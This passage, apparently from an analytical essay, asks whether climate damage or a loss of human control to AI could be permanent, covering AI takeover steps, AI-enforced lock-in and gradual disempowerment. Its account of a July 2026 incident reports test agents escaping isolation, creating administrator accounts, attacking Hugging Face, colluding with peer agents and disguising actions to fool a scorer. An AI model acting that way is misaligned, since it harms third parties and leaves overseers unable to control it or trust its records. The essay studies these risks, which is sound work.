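Parker and Irvine think people could prevent most sudden stops. The temperature would take months to rise noticeably, so any capable country with spare aircraft could restart the spraying in time. Modelling results in SRM360's *Termination shock* also show that restarting within a few months could avoid the rapid warming. But spare aircraft would not help if a disaster disabled every country able to fly them, and Parker and Irvine accept that the warming could then make the disaster worse. The same danger therefore remains in both papers, which differ mainly in how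 much they emphasise it.

Hartzmark and Shue assume a 0.5% chance each year that the spraying stops and never restarts. At that rate, the chance of a permanent stop is 39% over a century and 73% over 260 years, the time needed to return from 2.8°C to 1.5°C at 10 billion tonnes of removal a year. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since governments would have strong reasons to restart.

Even so, Hartzmark and Shue find that people are better off on average with the spraying than without it, partly because stopping does limited harm in their model. Stopping permanently lowers productivity, by 12.5% if carbon dioxide has reached 800 parts per million, and the returning heat does further damage. A world that had lost an eighth of its productivity could still repair its climate, so the result offers little reassurance about a harm as large as the end of industrial society.

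Baum and colleagues would decide whether to spray by comparing the chance of permanent collapse with and without it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance per century of a disaster large enough to stop the spraying. If the rapid warming that followed made one in 50 of those disasters permanent, it would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of permanent collapse, as much as Ord's estimate for climate change. The true share of disasters made permanent could be one in five or one in 5,000.

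### Humanity as a whole and particular peoples

If any capable country could restart the spraying, no country could end it alone. That protects the world against a sudden stop, but Parker and Irvine recognise that it could also trap people. If reflecting sunlight caused droughts in a poor region, the people there might have no way to make the rest of the world stop.

Warming can also take away a people's control over its future even if humanity as a whole keeps control. According to e-mc2.gr's *Are we ready for life beyond 1.5°C of global warming?*, Pacific islanders are already having to rethink statehood and territory, and Indonesia plans to move its capital from Jakarta to Borneo, partly because of the rising sea. A nation of low coral islands may have nowhere else to put its capital. Its people might keep their passports and elections but would need another country's permission to live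 anywhere. If the sea stayed high for thousands of years, they might never govern their own land again.

If a small group using AI to take permanent control of everyone else counts as a permanent loss of agency, the loss of an island nation should count too, although far fewer people would suffer it. An advocate of the AI argument can reply that the premise concerns humanity as a whole, and that people elsewhere could still act after an island nation was lost. But that reasoning would also exclude the takeover, because humanity would keep some agency through the group in control.

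### What would make climate damage absorbing?

Climate damage would leave humanity as a whole permanently unable to recover only after several things had gone wrong in turn. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before.

| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Warming reaches about 3°C or more | UNEP projects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, and hotter outcomes are well within the range | Strong |
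| The damage spreads through food, trade and governments | Estimates exist for crops, but not for the whole chain | Moderate for crops, weak for the rest |
| Every society able to repair the climate fails | Even the world wars left major industrial countries standing | Weak |
| The survivors never regain the ability | Arguments about fuel, skills and climate point both ways | Very weak |

Warming alone seems unlikely to make every capable society fail. Kemp and colleagues expect failures to begin in particular regions and then spread, which would give other countries time to respond. A nuclear war or a pandemic could disable all capable societies much faster, and warming might then prevent recovery. In that case, warming would be only part of the cause of the permanent loss.

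If the four steps have chances of 20%, 10%, 10% and 50%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, the combined chance is 1 in 1,000, the same as Ord's estimate. Raising the third chance to 50% makes the result 1 in 200. These numbers are only illustrative, but nobody has good enough evidence about the last two steps to choose between these two results.

The failure to rebuild would also have to be permanent. Survivors who failed for a thousand years might succeed once the climate had settled, and people can relearn lost skills. A shortage of coal is a better reason to expect permanent failure, because new coal takes millions of years to form. But it would make failure permanent only if survivors could never industrialise using charcoal, water power or the remaining coal.

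## What could make a loss of human control permanent?

After a loss of control to AI, AI systems with their own goals, or a ruling group whose AI obeys it, might try to stop people from regaining control, whereas nothing in a warmed world would try to stop people from repairing it. Most arguments that the loss would be permanent rely on this difference. In these arguments, people could lose control by three routes. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend, could take power. A small group of people could use obedient AI to entrench its values. Or people could gradually lose their part in the economy, culture and the state until none of these depended on them.

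### Misaligned AI takes power

Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and fewer interruptions. An AI system that planned well might therefore gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, whatever its goal was and without any hatred of people. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as a possibility that depends on the system and its constraints, not as a law. They also describe a sequence of failures that could lead from a dangerous AI process to a permanent catastrophe. For a takeover, the sequence would look roughly like this:

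1. The system gets access to things that matter in the outside world, such as money, networks and machines.
2. It acts faster or more widely than people can keep track of.
3. Developers and governments fail to stop it while they still can.
4. It gains enough weapons, energy and industry to manage without people's cooperation.
5. People never recover the means to take these back.

Each step toward a permanent loss of control needs its own evidence. For example, if an AI system outperformed every human programmer, that would be some evidence of what it could do with access to computers, but not of whether people could later regain control.

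If the takeover killed everyone, the loss of control would be permanent. If people survived, it would be permanent only if the AI kept power indefinitely, and the AI's goals might change along the way. AI systems already help to develop their successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could assure other countries that it will not use AI to trample on them, points out that steering one AI system reliably is hard and that steering many generations would presumably be harder. An AI in power might have the same trouble with its successors.

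Such changes would not necessarily help people. Even if the tenth generation of AI had quite different goals from the first, people would regain control only if those goals included giving it back, or if conflict between AI systems left an opening. A permanent loss of human control therefore requires less stability than permanent rule by one set of values. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill expects that AI which had disempowered humanity would probably go on building a growing civilisation of its own, so people would have more to overcome the longer they waited.

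Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the fullest account of how a set of values could last. They leave open whether stable institutions could exist after an AI takeover. But they doubt that ordinary human politics would continue if people failed to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. They think misaligned AI would more likely end up ruling the world.

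### A small group rules through obedient AI

Solving alignment would create a different danger, because AI that reliably obeys somebody can help that person stay in power. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s either uploading his mind to a computer or training a close imitation of himself using artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do practically all tasks at least as well as a human. Copies of Stalin could then fill every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. They would not age, and they would all share his ideas about communism.

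In another of MacAskill's examples, a regime preserves a constitution rather than a person. A country or alliance that dominates the world writes the constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. Military and police AIs obey the constitution, stop anyone from building AIs that don't, and refer disputes to this AGI. The rulers store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original to check the working AIs as they learn and change. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Two rival countries could bind each other in a similar way if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey their treaty.

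The population might not resent any of this. Most minds in such a world would probably be AIs, whose makers could choose their preferences, and people might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A regime would not need to watch its citizens if it knew they would never rebel. Rulers could also alter their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, might alter his so that no future evidence could weaken his faith.

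In most of these cases, somebody would still be able to change course. The dictator could abdicate, or the alliance could rewrite its constitution. MacAskill is wary of defining lock-in as a state that nobody can escape, because those in power could be able to change society and never do it. Finnveden and colleagues also avoid that definition and ask how probable change is, because it's hard to say what options an AI has if its makers built it to dislike certain changes. Under a permanent dictator, it would be more accurate to say that nobody able to reverse course would want to, rather than that nobody would be able to, as is usually said in comparisons with climate change.

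### What ended earlier regimes

Past regimes have fallen so regularly that one might expect every future regime to fall too. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. To test this expectation, Finnveden and colleagues examine why past governments fell or changed and ask whether those causes would still operate. The table lists the main causes they identify, with examples.

| What ended or changed regimes | Examples | How AI might remove the cause |
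|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The Allies defeated Nazi Germany; the Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government, or one overwhelmingly strong power, would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders brought new policies to the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and rulers can keep copies of them; medicine might also stop people from ageing |
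| Technological and social change | Farming favoured hierarchy; the printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Rulers could stay ahead of every rival or halt research, and eventually there might be nothing major left to invent |
| Rebellion | Armies staged coups or stood aside while others did | Loyal AI could replace soldiers, police and officials, and could overpower everyone else |

The evidence on some of these causes is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. A dictator who didn't age could still lose a war or fall to a coup. Sandberg's estimate is compatible with Caplan's argument, which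 is about ideological change rather than time in office.

Removing only one of the four causes may do little to prolong a regime. Suppose each cause has a 1% chance per year of ending it. Together, they end it after about 25 years on average. Removing one cause raises the average to about 33 years, removing two to 50, and removing three to 100. If the rulers remove all four, the regime never ends. Past regimes that dealt with one or two causes are therefore weak evidence about how long a regime that dealt with all four would last. By the same reasoning, a single cause that the rulers could not remove would eventually end the regime.

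Regimes might become safe from foreign intervention even without a world government. If defence became much easier than attack, several regimes could each hold their territory indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this might happen if people or AIs settled other star systems and those systems were easy to defend. But in the past, castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until somebody invented a way to overcome it.

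### Keeping the same values for millions of years

A regime that removed these causes would still need to remember its original values. Finnveden and colleagues compare preserved minds with writing. Readers of the Bible can't ask its authors what they think of a technology invented two thousand years later, but a preserved mind could answer such questions. Such a mind might be a detailed computer copy of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the regime's founders.

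Computers can store such a mind almost perfectly with digital error correction. In the simplest method, a computer keeps several copies of each 0 or 1 and regularly resets them all to the majority value. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is wrong is then about 1 in 3,400 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five and 1 in 2 billion with eleven. More efficient codes achieve similar reliability with much less storage.

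Computers can protect calculations in the same way, by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The number of copies needed grows with the logarithm of the calculation's length, so a calculation a thousand times longer needs only a few more copies of each step.

This assumes that the errors are independent, but a meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside at once. The regime would therefore keep copies all over the world and replace any it lost. After that, only a worldwide disaster or deliberate action could destroy its values.

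Error correction protects an AI's stored mind, but it doesn't stop the AI from reaching new conclusions as it learns. An AI running a government has to learn new facts and adjust its habits of thought. If its values are mixed up with those habits, as human values seem to be, learning might change its values too. Concepts can also shift. For example, an order to protect all citizens becomes unclear once some citizens are digital minds with a thousand copies each.

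Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with this, most of which use the original mind as a fixed reference:

- Before an important decision, the regime starts a fresh copy of the original and tells it only what it needs to know.
- It starts several copies, gives them the facts in different orders and checks whether they agree.
- It often resets working AIs to a state it has already tested, and has other AIs supervise any that need to learn for longer.
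- It inspects the AIs' internal workings for signs of doubt or disloyalty.

If the original copies keep disagreeing about a question, the regime can choose a safe answer and stop its AIs from considering the question again. A very cautious regime could ban philosophy, or stop all technological and social change so that no new questions come up.

These checks have gaps. Testers can't put an AI through a situation they can't produce. For instance, an AI might misbehave only after seeing the factors of a number too large for the testers to factor. Finnveden and colleagues would have other AIs supervise it whenever something that unusual happened, and would rely on inspection for the rest. Fresh copies also become less useful as the world changes. To judge a dispute in the year 50,000, a mind made in 2100 might have to learn so much that it was no longer really a fresh copy.

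A regime can avoid that problem by keeping the world the same, but it would then give up knowledge it may need to survive later dangers. If there is a moral truth to discover, regimes that keep thinking might all end up with similar values. Finnveden and colleagues accept that, in that case, only regimes that refused to think about certain questions could preserve a wide variety of values.

### Defending those values

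Finnveden and colleagues use the term "dominant institution" for a regime with unchallenged military and economic power, as many loyal AIs as it wants and a determination to stay in charge. Its AIs would do all the essential work, so people couldn't harm it by going on strike. Opponents would have to attack it, and it could use some of its AIs to watch for attacks.

In 2022, renting eight advanced chips, which together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, giving each of 8 billion people an AI guard around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times what the world economy now produces. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. Two decades at the slowest rate would cut the cost to about $20 trillion a year, and AGI might also make the world much richer.

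Finnveden and colleagues think a regime could probably manage with much less surveillance. It would mainly have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Their main uncertainty is computer security, because a single hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in one with many.

Natural disasters would threaten such a regime less than they threaten people. An asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption endangers humanity mostly by filling the air with dust, which blocks the sun and ruins harvests. AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared, and biological pandemics would not affect them. Over much longer periods, the regime would have to leave the Earth before the sun made it uninhabitable, and it might meet aliens at least as powerful as itself. Finnveden and colleagues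 cite models in which the first sighting of another civilisation is billions of years away.

### How long could it last, and how likely is it?

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that people could build a civilisation that stayed stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could remain completely static. Setting aside encounters with aliens, they also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. More cautiously, they say the idea deserves a probability of at least 20%.

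They call the arguments about storing values and defending a dominant institution solid. They are less sure that AI can be aligned with chosen values and that those values can be kept from drifting. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't show that they have found every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that a regime could practically eliminate the sources of drift it wanted to eliminate.

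These steps also rest on different kinds of evidence. Error correction is based on proven mathematics and works in computers today, but the claims about drift are reasoned guesses, because nobody has built an AGI or observed one running a country for a century. The alignment problem is somewhat easier than usual here, since a dominant institution would need AI only about as capable as people, could spend years examining each system, and could ban any AI that might outcompete its own.

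These are claims about what would be feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely it is. Perhaps almost nobody would build a regime that they could not later change. Or values might settle without anyone planning it, if people stopped ageing and could easily align AI with any goal. One of their arguments does bear on likelihood, and it works like the three-state chain. If a society has some chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually, unless that chance shrinks quickly enough.

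MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future turns out to be, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is his personal judgement, and it includes locking in good values as well as bad ones. It doesn't cover whether people could undo a lock-in that had already happened.

### From ten secure years to an indefinite reign

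A new regime could make its power permanent in stages, without starting from a million-year plan. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders are very likely to hold on to power for ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they'll keep power for another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that a regime could spread the work of making itself stable over centuries, learning how to design more reliable AI and putting off the decision about exactly which values to fix.

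Suppose the regime has a 10% chance of falling in its first period, and this chance halves in each later period, to 5%, 2.5% and so on. To find the chance that it never falls, multiply the chances of surviving each period:

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

The regime therefore has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the chance of falling instead stays at 10% per period, the regime is certain to fall eventually. The table compares the two cases using MacAskill's periods of 10, 20 and 40 years, with each later period twice as long as the one before.

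| Periods survived | Years in power | Chance if risk stays at 10% per period | Chance if risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 30 | 81% | 86% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | About 10.5 million | 12% | 81% |
| No limit | For ever | 0% | 81% |

In the last column, the regime's chance of falling is always above zero, but it shrinks so quickly that most of the risk comes in the first few periods and all the later risk together adds little. Opponents who wanted to stop the regime from becoming permanent would therefore have their best chance in the first 30 years, when it might still look like an ordinary government with some worrying plans.

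The risk has to fall fast enough, however. If it started at 10% and then fell to a half, a third, a quarter of that starting level, and so on, the regime would still be certain to collapse eventually, though it would have about a 47% chance of surviving a thousand periods.

A real regime might also face some danger that it could never reduce. Toby Ord estimates the existential risk to humanity from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. A regime that always faced that much risk, and no other, would last a million years on average, more than three times as long as humans have existed.

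MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for full lock-in. He suggests that the American founders may already have passed it, in a sense. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries, and they might last far longer if the United States builds superintelligent AI first and bases AI-enforced institutions on those values. The example stretches the idea, since nobody planned this in 1787, but it illustrates how ordinary politics could affect what later technology preserves.

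### Losing control without anyone taking it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without a dictator or a rebellious AI. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. People steer them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy, but the need for human work also gives people influence even when nobody is trying to use it. AI could remove that need.

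Companies make coffee and houses because people who have earned wages want to buy them. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, wages would dwindle and companies would increasingly serve whoever else had money. Companies would also be under pressure to let AI make their decisions, because close human supervision would make them slower than competitors that did without it.

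People might still live well on dividends or government payments while controlling less and less of the economy. In a worse scenario, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could no longer afford even basic necessities.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI companies to one that is funded by oil and can more easily neglect its citizens. Even tyrants have needed guards, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated army would remove that limit, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they started.

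In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep producing and spreading such an ideology without any human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. People shared its conversations online, which became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then easily slip into the same personality. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that AI systems can pass on a pattern nobody meant to teach them.

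Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to protect people from the economy, and on voters to control the state, can move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend entirely on a government that no longer needs them. The companies also have plenty of money to influence that government.

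The case for permanence is that people could lose the means they have used to correct bad institutions. Strikes, boycotts, tax revolts and mutinies work by withdrawing something that others need. If nobody needs people's work, taxes or obedience, withdrawing them achieves nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki would still want an explanation of why every other means of restoring human control had failed.

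Competition is part of that explanation. A country that put people back in charge of its companies and army might become poorer and weaker than its rivals, so the major countries would have to do it together. People might also have lost the skills they would need to take over. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that once human institutions fall below a certain level of ability, rebuilding them means paying people to do work that AI already does better. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions pass the point of no return after 15–20 years, or 25–35 years with standard safeguards. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions and are weak evidence about real governments.

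Humanity also has no central authority that could decide to stop handing control to AI. Chin and colleagues describe humanity's loss of control as a build-up of many local, often sensible, decisions to hand things over. They add that humanity has so far been resilient because its many parts tended to fail in different ways. If most governments and companies came to rely on the same few AI systems, they might all fail in the same way, leaving fewer places from which recovery could begin.

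Even so, the argument for permanence is weaker here than for a dominant institution. Lost skills and obstacles to cooperation make recovery difficult, but people can overcome both, and in this scenario there may be nobody trying to stop them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A major war or severe warming could interrupt it, but that would help people regain control only if they could still run things themselves.

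Gradual displacement could also lead to a regime that is much harder to overthrow. A government might automate its army simply because its rivals were doing so, with no plan to rule forever. That government, and anyone who later seized it, would then have an army that never refuses an order.

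## Could people regain control after losing it?

In the three-state chain, a 1% chance of recovery per decade was enough to keep people in control half the time over the long run. The argument from permanence therefore depends on there being at least one kind of loss from which people would have almost no chance of recovering. So far, companies have lost control of AI systems only briefly. Peoples ruled by empires and dictators have also regained power, sometimes after centuries.

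### How OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It gave each task to an agent, a copy of a model that works through many steps by itself, and meant to keep the agents apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages anyway. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

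The three investigators come from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts but did not pay them. They did not examine how OpenAI responded, so the account of the response comes mostly from OpenAI. The dates in the table come from two OpenAI documents, its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

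| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, security staff rebuild the affected service, but agents regain access by 8 July |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has found an intruder |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own network |
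| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity with the attack on Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models mainly responsible |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so detection took at most five days. The language models it uses to sort through security records flagged the break-in, according to SecurityBrief UK. Its staff then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruders had touched.

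OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. Its own alert came nearly eight weeks after the sightings in May. The staff who dealt with the outage in early July had not understood what those sightings meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

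Staff had to act on many systems to stop the agents. In the first hours of 20 July, they ended six programs that agents had started, disabled 311 file stores that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also blocked the test across the company, cut the research computers off from outside networks and began rebuilding the compromised machines. By 23 July they thought they had shut down everything that used that family of models, but they later found one more version, which they shut down on 29 July.

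The attack had faded well before then. Wijk and colleagues found that activity dropped on 12 July, when many agents, including every central coordinator the investigators could identify, had reached the end of their runs. The agents had also found little in the attack that helped them with their tests. But even though those runs had ended, agents running a different model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access inside OpenAI on 19 July.

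The damage was small. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently related to the tests, according to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

Other companies had similar incidents. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reported that three Anthropic models had hacked into three organisations during tests. Anthropic disclosed this days after OpenAI's announcement, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. These are only the cases that people noticed, so they can't show how often such incidents are missed.

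There are also only five cases, counting one intrusion for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. Even if people fully regained control every time, the true chance of failure in such a case could be as high as 45%. With a 55% chance of success each time, five successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20.

### Why a more capable system could be harder to stop

OpenAI had advantages in July that people might not have next time. The agents were running on its own computers. Only a small number of its staff used the main model, so it could shut the model down without harming anyone who relied on it. If hospitals and electricity companies had depended on that model, OpenAI might have hesitated. Ordinary precautions also still make a large difference to present systems. OpenAI had run the tests with reduced safeguards, and when it later tested with the instructions and software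 that surround its public chatbot, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

The agents also put little effort into hiding from people. At least a fifth of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained a disguised action. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not a human reader. But people rely on the same records to find out what happened, so if a more capable system falsified them well, its developers might wrongly believe they had regained control.

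OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning more widely. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made this estimate already knowing what to look for. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is a great improvement on eight weeks, but it depends on the monitor raising an alarm.

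Two months after the attack, Paul Christiano warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI with human feedback and later worked on AI safety for the American government. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and described these numbers as a rough statement of his beliefs rather than the result of a precise model.

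Christiano expects the danger to come from AI that can do all the work of AI research. Each improvement would produce more and better artificial researchers, which would make further improvements. He thinks this could bring more progress in algorithms within six months than the world has seen in the nearly ten years since researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Developers also train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done. If people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently.

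In a November interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within a year nearer to 10% than 1%. He also worried that if a company delayed releasing a dangerous system, thieves might steal the system or the methods for building it. A company can lock away its own copies of a model, as OpenAI could in July, but not copies that someone else has stolen.

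Christiano argues that the loss of control would be permanent mainly because people would have little chance of competing with AI systems so much more capable than they are. The July incident is weak evidence against this view, because the agents from which OpenAI's staff regained control had plans the staff could read and ran on computers the company owned. Nobody knows how far that success would extend to systems that could outthink people.

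### Colonies that became independent

A large gap in power has not always led to permanent rule. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) notes that powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually gained independence. It gives these examples in response to the fear that AI will dominate people as people dominate other animals.

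Independence from foreign rule could take a long time: British rule in India lasted 190 years, counting from the Battle of Plassey in 1757. If a typical spell of foreign rule lasted 200 years, the chance of recovery would be about 5% per decade. In the three-state chain, with a 1% chance of losing control per decade, people would then spend only about a sixth of the time without control, so losing control to AI would be terrible but far from permanent.

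However, colonial rulers and dictators usually depended on the people they ruled. The table gives four examples of how people regained power, with an assessment of whether each method could work against AI.

| Where and when | What helped people regain power | Could it work against AI rulers? |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 1791–1804 | Enslaved people did the plantation work and greatly outnumbered their masters; yellow fever killed thousands of French soldiers | Not if machines did the work, and disease would not affect them |
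| India, 1947 | Britain needed Indian soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and the Second World War had exhausted it | Only the exhaustion, if AI rulers fought a costly war among themselves |
| Philippines, 1986 | Part of the army changed sides, and other soldiers would not attack the crowds | Only if AI soldiers could refuse orders |
| Chile, 1988–1990 | General Pinochet lost a vote that his own constitution required, and other commanders would not help him overturn it | Only if AI rulers kept to rules that could remove them |

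Counting countries also leaves out many peoples. In North America and Australia, settlers mostly wanted land, not the labour of the people already living there. Settlers controlled the states that later became independent, and the peoples they displaced have regained only partial self-government. This is a closer parallel to AI that needs land and energy but not human workers.

Rulers have sometimes mistakenly given people a chance to remove them. In 1975, Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, jailed her opponents and later postponed elections. She called an election in 1977, apparently expecting to win, and lost. AI rulers that could better predict how people would vote would be less likely to call an election they would lose.

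The best reply is that the powerful sometimes give way on moral grounds. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, while many planters were still profiting from it. Revolts by enslaved people had made slavery more dangerous to maintain, but a long public campaign had also persuaded many people with influence in Parliament that it was wrong. People living under AI could hope for something similar if moral arguments could move the AI or the humans directing it, but a ruler that didn't need or care about them would have little reason to listen.

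Grace and Young also compare people surrounded by advanced AI to a child monarch with far more competent advisers. A regency usually ends when the child grows up, but people might not catch up with AI even after centuries.

### Would AI rulers change, quarrel or step down?

AI rulers might lose power even if people could not take it from them. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his own argument that this may be the most important century for humanity. He thinks technology could remove most of the things that have changed societies in the past. He is less sure that it could remove competition, because even a government with complete control at home could face an attack from outside. He takes this objection from Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog.

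Karnofsky gives several reasons why competition might end. A developer only a few months ahead might quickly gain a technological lead equivalent to several centuries and overpower everyone else. Or the major powers might divide up the galaxy and agree never to enter one another's territory. He doesn't claim to know that either would happen.

But competition could continue for ever without helping people. According to Karnofsky's summary, Hanson expects the population to grow until almost everyone has to work constantly to survive. Karnofsky thinks this pressure might fill most of the galaxy with the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings. AI regimes could rise and fall many times in such a world while people stayed powerless. So although Hanson's objection is a good reason to doubt that one government would rule for ever, it gives us little reason to expect that humans would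 govern again.

People might do better by siding with some AI systems against others. Grace and Young suggest that AI systems could compete for human users, much as companies compete for customers, and that this would give people some protection from untrustworthy systems. This works only while people have money or legal rights that are useful to the AI systems. Without them, people might end up like the Tlaxcalans, who helped the Spanish defeat the Aztecs in 1521. The Tlaxcalans won privileges that most of their neighbours lacked, but they remained Spanish subjects for three centuries.

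The July attack gives a little evidence about whether AI systems would side with people against other AI systems. According to OpenAI, some agents refused to join because they judged the attack unethical, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents active on the message board once the attack was under way, more than 90% quickly joined. Agents often recognised that the attack was wrong but joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their "peers".

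Random drift in AI rulers' values would be unlikely to make them give up power, but the drift might not be random. Developers train AI on human writing, much of which defends freedom and self-government, so an AI that had taken power might conceivably come to regret it.

Even if an AI handed back control, people would keep it for long only if the AI also left them able to prevent another takeover.

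### What people would need to have ready

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin and colleagues, gives an account of control that can also be used to judge whether people are able to recover it. In this account, besides the ability to set new goals and a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, people need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, including enough power, reach and time to react. The goals of the different parts of their organisation must also fit together well enough.

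OpenAI met these requirements in July, though not smoothly. Its managers could set a new goal of stopping the agents, and had the authority and machines to pursue it. The loop had failed in May, when staff saw warnings but the people who could have acted on them did not understand their importance. Once the company knew what was happening, its own teams, outside experts and Hugging Face all worked towards the same goal.

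Survivors of a worldwide AI takeover might agree that they wanted their freedom back but lack the means to regain it. They would have to communicate over networks that the AI controlled and overcome the systems running its factories and weapons. They also might not agree, because some groups might be doing well under AI rule and prefer to keep it.

Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at a higher one. OpenAI, for example, lost control of a test but kept control of the company, so its managers could step in. If they had failed, the American government could have stepped in. If people lost control at the top, nobody above them could step in, and they would have to start from whatever still worked at lower levels, such as a region with its own power supply or an army that could fight without AI.

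This is an argument for resilience, which means keeping enough separate ways of doing things that one failure can't disable them all. A hospital could train its staff to work without AI, and a government could avoid depending on a single supplier. OpenAI similarly recommends protecting computer systems with several overlapping controls that work independently, because no single one is completely reliable.

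Safety checks protect much better when their failures are independent. Suppose a company has three checks, each of which misses a dangerous system 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three fail together only one time in 1,000. If all three use the same AI model and share its blind spots, they could fail together one time in ten. Hugging Face caught the July attack through its separate monitoring while OpenAI was still unaware that its own agents were involved.

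Resilience is most convincing as a defense against accidents and against AI that isn't trying to keep control. A storm that knocks out a power station doesn't target the backup generators, but an AI system trying to keep control might disable them first, or wait until people had stopped paying for them. The case for preparing is still strong, because most losses of control might be much less severe than a takeover by a superintelligence, and good preparation could keep them from getting worse.

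People could also count as having recovered without controlling every AI system again. Chin and colleagues think people could keep control of the things they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling AI. A country that could feed and defend itself might live alongside AI systems that it couldn't switch off, but it would be safe only as long as those systems left it alone or it could keep them out.

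Any plan would work better if people used it early. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 20% chance of regaining control in the first year after a takeover and that this chance halves each year as the AI secures its position.

| When people begin trying to recover | Chance that they ever succeed |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 35% |
| After one year | 19% |
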